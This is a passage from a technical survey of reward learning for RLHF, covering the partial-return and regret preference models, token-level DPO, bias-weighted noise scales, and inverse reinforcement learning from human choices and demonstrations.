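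People in this task knew the true rewards and could see the whole map. The regret model assumes that judges can recognise the best course of action, which is less plausible for a chess position or a legal argument. The model also brings back the computation that partial return avoids, since the analyst needs V* for each candidate reward function.

### Changing the judges instead of the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to judge the way an algorithm assumes they do, in three experiments with the same delivery task. In one, the screen showed each clip's partial return or regret. In another, participants learned to calculate one of these numbers and practised using it. The last changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which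 path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows how often people picked the clip that the target model ranks higher.

| Change | Target | People (changed / control) | Control | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
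| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the numbers had a large effect, but it requires knowing the reward function the analyst is trying to infer. Training is more practical and worked about as well. Rewording the question moved people's answers towards partial return but not towards regret. In all three control groups, regret already predicted people's answers better than partial return did. This agrees with the earlier study, and it left less room to move answers further towards regret.

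The significance tests treat the comparisons as independent, but in the training and question experiments, each group's 400-plus comparisons came from only nine or ten people. A few unusual participants could therefore account for the smaller effects.

Two follow-ups gave weaker results. When people trained on the delivery task and then judged spaceships with different rewards, agreement with partial return rose from 60% to 86%, but agreement with regret stayed at 73%. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since these participants found it harder to concentrate. In a version of the delivery task with random outcomes, neither the question about decision-making nor a new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly shifted people's preferences in the intended direction.

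Closer agreement usually led to better inferred rewards, but not when people were trained to judge by partial return. They followed the model well, yet the rewards inferred from their choices often led to poor driving. The researchers trace this at least partly to the problem with tasks that can end early. Adding 50 artificial comparisons between a van that had arrived and one that was still driving improved the results.

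Training can also make people report something other than what they think. Those trained to judge by partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for regret. This needn't be a problem if the analyst wants their view of the rewards within a clip, but their answers no longer show which behaviour they think is better overall.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

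Most RLHF systems assume partial return, but people seem to judge more by regret. Knox and colleagues (2023) examine what these systems learn as a result. The two formulas are the same except that one sums rewards and the other sums advantages. So when people compare by regret, an algorithm that fits "rewards" to their comparisons learns the advantages instead.

Using these advantages as rewards does surprisingly little harm. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0 and all the others have negative advantages, so an agent that maximises its total reward takes the best action in every state, whatever γ is. It doesn't need to plan, since it can pick the action with the highest advantage at each step. This also offers a better account of chatbots. If judges already consider what an answer leads to, the score of a clarifying question includes the value of the better answer that follows,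 so it is right to maximise each score separately.

Estimated advantages contain errors, though, and planning can magnify them. If the estimate for driving round a block is slightly above 0, a van that maximises its total estimated advantage will circle the block for as long as it can. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend just picking the action with the highest estimated advantage at each step, which doesn't add up the errors in this way.

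The other danger is a change in the environment. Suppose the new upkeep begins and good machines stop wearing out. An assistant that treats the old advantages as rewards assigns a cost of 0 to keeping a worn machine and 0.1 to replacing it, so it never replaces the machine. At γ = 0.9, keeping the worn machine costs the owner 10 in total, while replacing it immediately would have cost her 2.

### Preference optimisation without a reward model

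Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. It trains a chatbot on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward function. *From r to Q* (2024) analyses DPO one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state s is the text so far, the action a is the next token, and the next state s′ is the text with that token added. Future rewards are not discounted.

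RLHF usually penalises a chatbot for moving away from a reference model π_ref, typically the chatbot as it was before this training. With a weight of τ on the penalty, the best policy follows a softmax rule with

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + τ log π_ref(a|s) + V(s′)

and τ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Combining the two gives

r(s,a) = τ log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] + V(s) − V(s′)

This is the equation behind the shaping theorem, with a reference model added. An appendix to *2D-DPO* (2024) sums it over a whole answer. Every V cancels except the first, because a finished answer has no future value:

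total reward = V(prompt) + τ Σ log[π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)]

V(prompt) is the same for two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula then depends only on the policy, which DPO adjusts to fit the comparisons. After training, the chatbot's token probabilities encode Q, up to a constant in each state.

An example shows how the log ratios differ from rewards. Suppose an answer has two words. If the first word is A, the answer is worth 2 with a good second word and 0 otherwise. If the first word is B, the answer is worth 0. The reference model picks every word with probability 1/2, and τ = 1. The best policy starts with A 81% of the time and, after A, picks the good ending 88% of the time. The log ratios are 0.48 for A and 0.57 for the good ending. A earns nothing by itself, but its log ratio is positive because it makes the good ending possible. If an app cut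 every answer off after one word and those answers were worthless, A would still have a higher log ratio than B.

It makes no difference here whether judges think in terms of partial return or regret. Knox and colleagues showed that the two models agree when both clips start in the same state and run to the end, provided that each action has only one possible outcome. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also shows that the token-level Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to the regret model. The two can differ for unfinished answers, but standard DPO doesn't compare those. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) describes this as a weakness, since a model of preferences between whole answers doesn't cover preferences between their beginnings. In conversations with several turns, it again matters whether judges think in terms of partial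 return or regret.

### Adjusting the noise scale for biased judges

All these models treat errors as random noise around a sum of rewards or advantages, but judges also err systematically. In one experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who cares about social justice. Most judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, although the first can't be more probable than the second. A chatbot trained on such judgements may learn to make the same mistake.

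Calibrating a single noise scale, as in the last section, can't correct this. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own scale. A language model estimates the probability D that a bias influenced the judge's choice, and then

1/σ = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which 1/σ falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. Crucially, D depends on the answer the judge chose. Someone who gets the Linda question right keeps a high 1/σ, although the question invites a mistake.

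This can reverse the majority's ranking. Suppose three judges out of four pick the biased answer. With σ = 1 for everyone, the analyst infers that the correct answer is worse by 1.1. If 1/σ is instead 0.9 for the judge who was right and 0.1 for the others, the analyst infers from the same choices that the correct answer is better by 1.7. The ranking flips whenever 1/σ is more than three times as high for the judge who was right as for the others. If all four judges had picked the biased answer, no noise scale could have reversed the ranking.

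Horter and colleagues tested the method on a large collection of questions about 29 biases, with three simulated biased choices for every correct one. Training with the method raised a language model's accuracy from 42.4% to 67.6%, while training with σ = 1 throughout reduced it to 1.8%. With five biased choices for every correct one, the method still reached 53.5%.

The improvement depends on how well the detector recognises each bias. For the 21 biases it recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed scale. For the four where it did little better than chance, the difference was at most one point. The researchers had also corrected the detector with 20 labelled examples of each bias, so the knowledge of which judgements to distrust comes from outside the comparisons, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

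That knowledge is uncontroversial for the Linda question, which has a right answer. It is more controversial when a judge prefers a blunt answer to a tactful one, because a detector might classify her taste as a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and defend the method only for errors that psychologists have documented well. All the biased choices in their tests were simulated, so it is not yet known how well the detector identifies real judges' mistakes.

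Judges may also overlook some features of the behaviour they compare. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give each feature of a robot's behaviour its own rationality coefficient in each comparison, with 0 for a feature the judge ignores. If someone has taught a robot to carry coffee but paid little attention to how close it gets to people, the robot asks them to compare two movements that differ in that distance and explains that they should focus on it. In simulations with few questions, focusing the questions on poorly taught features improved on standard methods by up to 30.8%. In a study with real users, both the choice of questions and the explanations significantly improved the inferred rewards.

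The explanations work only if people follow them. After telling the judge to focus on distance, the robot assumes that only distance affects her answer. If she rejects a movement because the cup tilts, the robot will infer that she objected to the distance.

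## From 2023: learning rewards from human actions as feedback

People have to stop what they are doing to compare clips or answers for a machine, but many of their everyday decisions already leave records, such as a doctor's prescriptions or a driver's routes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li, Yang and Wang (2023) proposed using such records as the feedback in RLHF. They assume that a person's choices follow a dynamic discrete choice model, infer the person's reward from those choices, and compute a policy for a machine to follow. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists their method under "action-based feedback".

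The machine is meant to make better choices than the person. In the model, the person discounts the future by γ and chooses with some randomness, while the machine tries to maximize total undiscounted reward over a fixed number of steps, H. If the inferred rewards are right, the machine could therefore recommend exercise to someone too short-sighted to take it up.

### From choices to a policy

The method, Dynamic-Choice-Pessimistic-Policy-Optimization (DCPPO), uses n records of the same person, each H steps long. They contain states and actions but no rewards. The analyst has to supply γ, and σ is 1.

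1. **Estimate Q.** For each step, the algorithm finds the Q that makes the recorded actions most probable under the softmax rule. As in Hotz and Miller's inversion, choices leave the level of Q in each state open, so the algorithm sets the Q of one reference action to zero in every state.
2. **Recover the reward.** Averaging Q over the estimated choice probabilities gives V. The algorithm then regresses Q(s,a) − γV(s′) on features of the state and action, where s′ is the state that came next in the record. The fitted values are the rewards. Since Q and V are already fixed, the randomness of s′ adds noise to this regression but no bias.
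3. **Plan cautiously.** Working backwards from the last step, the algorithm values each action at r̂(s,a) + E[V(s′)] − Γ(s,a) and picks the highest. Here r̂ is the inferred reward, V is now the machine's own value, and Γ is a penalty that grows as similar records become scarcer.

Researchers call the third step pessimism. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) explains it with a one-off choice, where the machine picks the option with the highest estimate minus a multiple of its uncertainty. Suppose a motorway has an estimated reward of 0.6 from 400 trips and a mountain road 0.8 from four trips. If the uncertainty is one over the square root of the number of trips, the penalised values are 0.55 and 0.30, so the machine takes the motorway. A machine that could experiment would add the uncertainty instead and try the mountain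 road to find out whether it is better. DCPPO can't experiment, so it couldn't correct an overestimate that arose by chance.

*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) describes a method by Zhao and colleagues (2023) that applies the penalty earlier, by lowering the inferred reward itself for states and actions with few records.

### What the theorem guarantees

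Li and colleagues prove their main result for rewards and expected future values that are weighted sums of d features. With probability at least 1 − δ, the machine's total reward falls short of the best possible by at most

C (1 + γ) |A| d^(3/2) H² e^H √(log(dHn/δ)/n)

where |A| is the number of actions and C is a constant. Halving this bound takes about four times as many records.

The records need to cover only the optimal policy. If the analyst can simply list the states and actions, this means that each state and action must occur at least κ times as often in the records as it would under the optimal policy, for some fixed κ above zero. The reasoning takes three steps:

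1. With high probability, the penalty is at least as large as the error in each estimate, so the machine never overvalues a policy.
2. The machine picks the policy with the highest penalised value, which is therefore at least the penalised value of the optimal policy.
3. The penalised value of the optimal policy is below its true value by at most twice the penalties along its own path.

The machine's loss is therefore at most twice those penalties. The machine may badly undervalue actions that the person rarely took, but this doesn't increase the loss if the optimal policy doesn't use them.

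Even this much coverage can be hard to get when the optimal policy requires a long series of unattractive choices. Suppose it requires ten in a row, and the person makes each with probability 27%. She completes the series about once in 500,000 attempts. Since C is proportional to 1/√κ, the bound becomes about 700 times looser than with full coverage.

The factor e^H is a bigger problem. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with ten steps to go, one action's Q can exceed another's by nearly 10, which makes the worse action about 22,000 times less likely. Mistaking a probability of 1 in 22,000 for 2 in 22,000 changes the estimated Q by 0.69. Each additional step requires more than seven times as much data to keep the bound the same.

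Li and colleagues say their result almost matches the standard one for data with recorded rewards, apart from a factor of |A|e^H, which is about 44,000 with two actions and ten steps. This factor also enters the penalty, so even with one feature and the theorem's unstated constant taken as 1, an action needs more than 50 billion records before its penalty falls below 10, the largest possible total reward. Until then, the penalty can cancel the value of every action and leave the machine no basis for choosing. A user could set a smaller penalty by hand, but the theorem would no longer apply.

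Li and colleagues leave open whether the factor of e^H can be reduced, but it surely can for people with little foresight. A completely myopic person's Q is her immediate reward, which never exceeds 1, so the same proof would give a factor of e instead.

The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, with people or in simulation. Its value therefore depends on whether its assumptions are reasonable, and two of them need a closer look.

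### Values without the noise term

In Rust's model, V is the average of the Q's plus the entropy of the person's choice, because she benefits from her shocks. DCPPO uses only the average. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the values have a different form if the shocks count as part of the reward, and say that this would not complicate their analysis.

The calculation is easy to change, since the analyst can compute the entropy from the estimated choice probabilities. But the two versions make different assumptions about the person. The plain average suits someone whose random choices are mistakes that she correctly expects to keep making. Li and colleagues say instead that the person sees the shocks and takes the action with the highest total, as Rust's owner does.

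If the records do come from someone like Rust's owner, the missing term ends up in the inferred reward:

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[entropy of her choice in s′]

In the two-state machine example, with γ = 0.9, her choices have an entropy of 0.50 when the machine is good and 0.68 when it is worn. The inferred reward is therefore too high by 0.61 for keeping the machine, which leads to a worn one, and by 0.45 for replacing it, which leads to a good one. Even with the right levels of Q, the analyst would infer a replacement cost of about 2.15 instead of 2.

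### Setting one action's value to zero

The other assumption is that the reference action, a₀, has a Q of zero in every state. Li and colleagues write that this does not affect their further analysis. But Kang and most economists instead fix the action's immediate reward and work out its future value.

Suppose the true value of Q(s,a₀) is c(s). Choices still reveal the differences between actions, so the first step finds Q(s,a) − c(s) instead of Q(s,a), and V(s) − c(s) instead of V(s). The second step then gives

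r̂(s,a) = [Q(s,a) − c(s)] − γE[V(s′) − c(s′)] = r(s,a) − c(s) + γE[c(s′)]

This is potential shaping, which would be harmless if the machine discounted by γ as the person does. Without discounting, the total reward over H steps changes by

−c(s₁) − (1 − γ)[c(s₂) + … + c(s_H)]

The first term is the same for every policy. The rest penalizes reaching states where a₀ is valuable. This penalty is zero if γ = 1, and it makes no difference if c is the same in every state. Otherwise, the machine can choose the wrong policy no matter how many records it has.

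This is clearest when the person is myopic. Suppose the machine's owner has a γ of 0 and her usual rewards, and that the new upkeep prevents good machines from wearing out. She replaces a worn machine 27% of the time and a good one 12% of the time. With γ = 0, the inferred reward of an action is its advantage over the reference action in the same state.

| | True rewards | Keeping set to zero | Replacing set to zero |
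|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a good machine | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Keep a worn machine | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Replace a good machine | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Replace a worn machine | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Best 12-month plan for a worn machine | Replace now | Never replace | Replace now |
| True total under that plan | −2 | −12 | −2 |

Setting the value of replacing to zero works because replacing costs the same in both states, but setting the value of keeping to zero hides the running cost of a worn machine. The owner's choices don't show which assumption is right.

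The planner could avoid the error by using the owner's γ, but it would be as short-sighted as she is. Planning for a year requires knowing how much better a good machine is than a worn one, which no one can infer from a myopic person's choices. An analyst who knew each state's true reward for keeping the machine could work backwards from the last month and recover all the other rewards.

The zero is correct if a₀ ends the process and is worth nothing, as when a reader leaves a fiction platform for good. In effect, the theorem requires such an action, because it sets all the features of a₀ to zero. The expected future value after a₀ is then zero whatever the next state is worth, which makes sense only if there is no next state.

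### Rewards from demonstrated answers

The problem also disappears when each choice stands alone, as when a chatbot gives one answer to one prompt. Developers usually train chatbots on demonstrations, which are prompts with good answers, before using comparisons. This supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate the demonstrated answers by raising the probability it gives to each of their tokens. Developers could also infer an explicit reward from the demonstrations and use it to rank new answers or train the model on its own attempts. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) reviews work on inferring such rewards.

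Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, present the problem as discrete choice, with the prompt x as the state and a complete answer y as the action. For a given reward, the model answers with probability

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/τ)

where π₀ is the reference model and τ the penalty weight, as in RLHF. The analyst then looks for the reward that makes the demonstrated answers most probable. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) takes this maximum-likelihood approach, which Zeng, Hong and Garcia had earlier applied to ordinary MDPs.

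If the reward can be any function, learning a reward can't fit the demonstrations better than imitation does, because the reward τ log[p(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] exactly reproduces whatever probabilities p(y|x) SFT learns. Any benefit over imitation has to come from restricting the reward or from how the model is trained afterwards.

### Eight features instead of a free reward

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) restrict the reward to a function of eight numbers that describe each answer: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the answer's length, and its mix of topics. Their method, PARED, trains a simple classifier to tell demonstrations from the model's own answers using these numbers, their squares and their products. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that an answer is a demonstration.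 As the model improves, the researchers retrain the classifier on the model's recent answers.

They tested PARED on a model with 3 billion parameters, using demonstrations for two audiences, adults and children. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, leaving out ties.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
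|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED without SFT | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0% | – |
| SFT, then maximising the two scores | 73.8% | – |

With 4,000 demonstrations, PARED improved results when added to SFT but couldn't replace it. With 500, PARED alone did somewhat better than SFT, perhaps because a reward with few parameters needs less data. Maximising only helpfulness and harmlessness made the fine-tuned model worse, so the classifier had learned something useful about how demonstrations combine the features.

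PARED's advantage over DPO is less certain, because their 95% intervals overlap (83.0 to 88.2% for PARED, 78.9 to 84.7% for DPO). DPO used the same demonstrations as preferred answers and the model's own answers as rejected ones. Some of the improvement over SFT may therefore come from contrasting good answers with the model's own, which doesn't require inferring an explicit reward. The reward was also only modestly useful for picking the best of 16 answers, since the judge preferred the highest-reward answer to a random one 58.2% of the time.

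### Rewards from the fine-tuned model itself

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) if each token is treated as an action and the discount factor γ is 1. The fine-tuned model's log π is then a shaped version of the reward.

A model trained to maximise log π plus entropy would only reproduce π. Li, Vu and colleagues therefore reward each token by how much more probable it is under the finished model than under a copy saved halfway through SFT. If a token's probability rose from 40% to 60%, its reward is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Training on this reward pushes the model further in the direction SFT was already moving it. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) uses a similar ratio, with the model from before SFT in place of the halfway copy.

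The method of Li, Vu and colleagues consistently improved on SFT across four pretrained models and four sets of test prompts. Its token rewards can also help locate mistakes. When the researchers changed "5 × 1.2" to "5 × 2.2" in a correct answer about overtime pay, the method gave the wrong digit a low reward.

Results for reasoning problems are more mixed. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts adversarial IRL and reports higher accuracy than SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. But this count uses the best version of the reward for each combination, which favours the new method. In some training runs, the learned reward kept rising without a lasting gain in accuracy, especially when the method rewarded smaller reasoning steps.

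### Human foresight or likely text

None of these methods infers how far ahead a person looks. Zeng, Viano and colleagues treat an answer as a single choice with no later consequences, and PARED scores finished answers. Li, Vu and colleagues include future values but fix γ at 1, which assumes the writer gives full weight to the rest of the answer when choosing each token. The text provides no way to test this assumption, because a reward of log π fits it at any γ. The order of the words also may not match the order of the person's decisions, since people go back and revise.

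*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) allows for imperfect demonstrators. In its language-model experiment, five demonstrators with different strengths across the available tools solve arithmetic problems, and the comparison method gives each demonstrator its own noise scale. But the researchers constructed these demonstrators, so the experiment doesn't test a model of how people err or plan.

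Many of the demonstrations don't come from people. GPT-5.1 wrote the ones in PARED's main test, despite the paper's title, and the data of Li, Vu and colleagues include synthetic answers from language models. A reward inferred from such text describes what those models tend to write. Researchers would need records of people's decisions over time for evidence of human foresight, such as whether a student using a chatbot asks for a hint or the full solution as an exam approaches.
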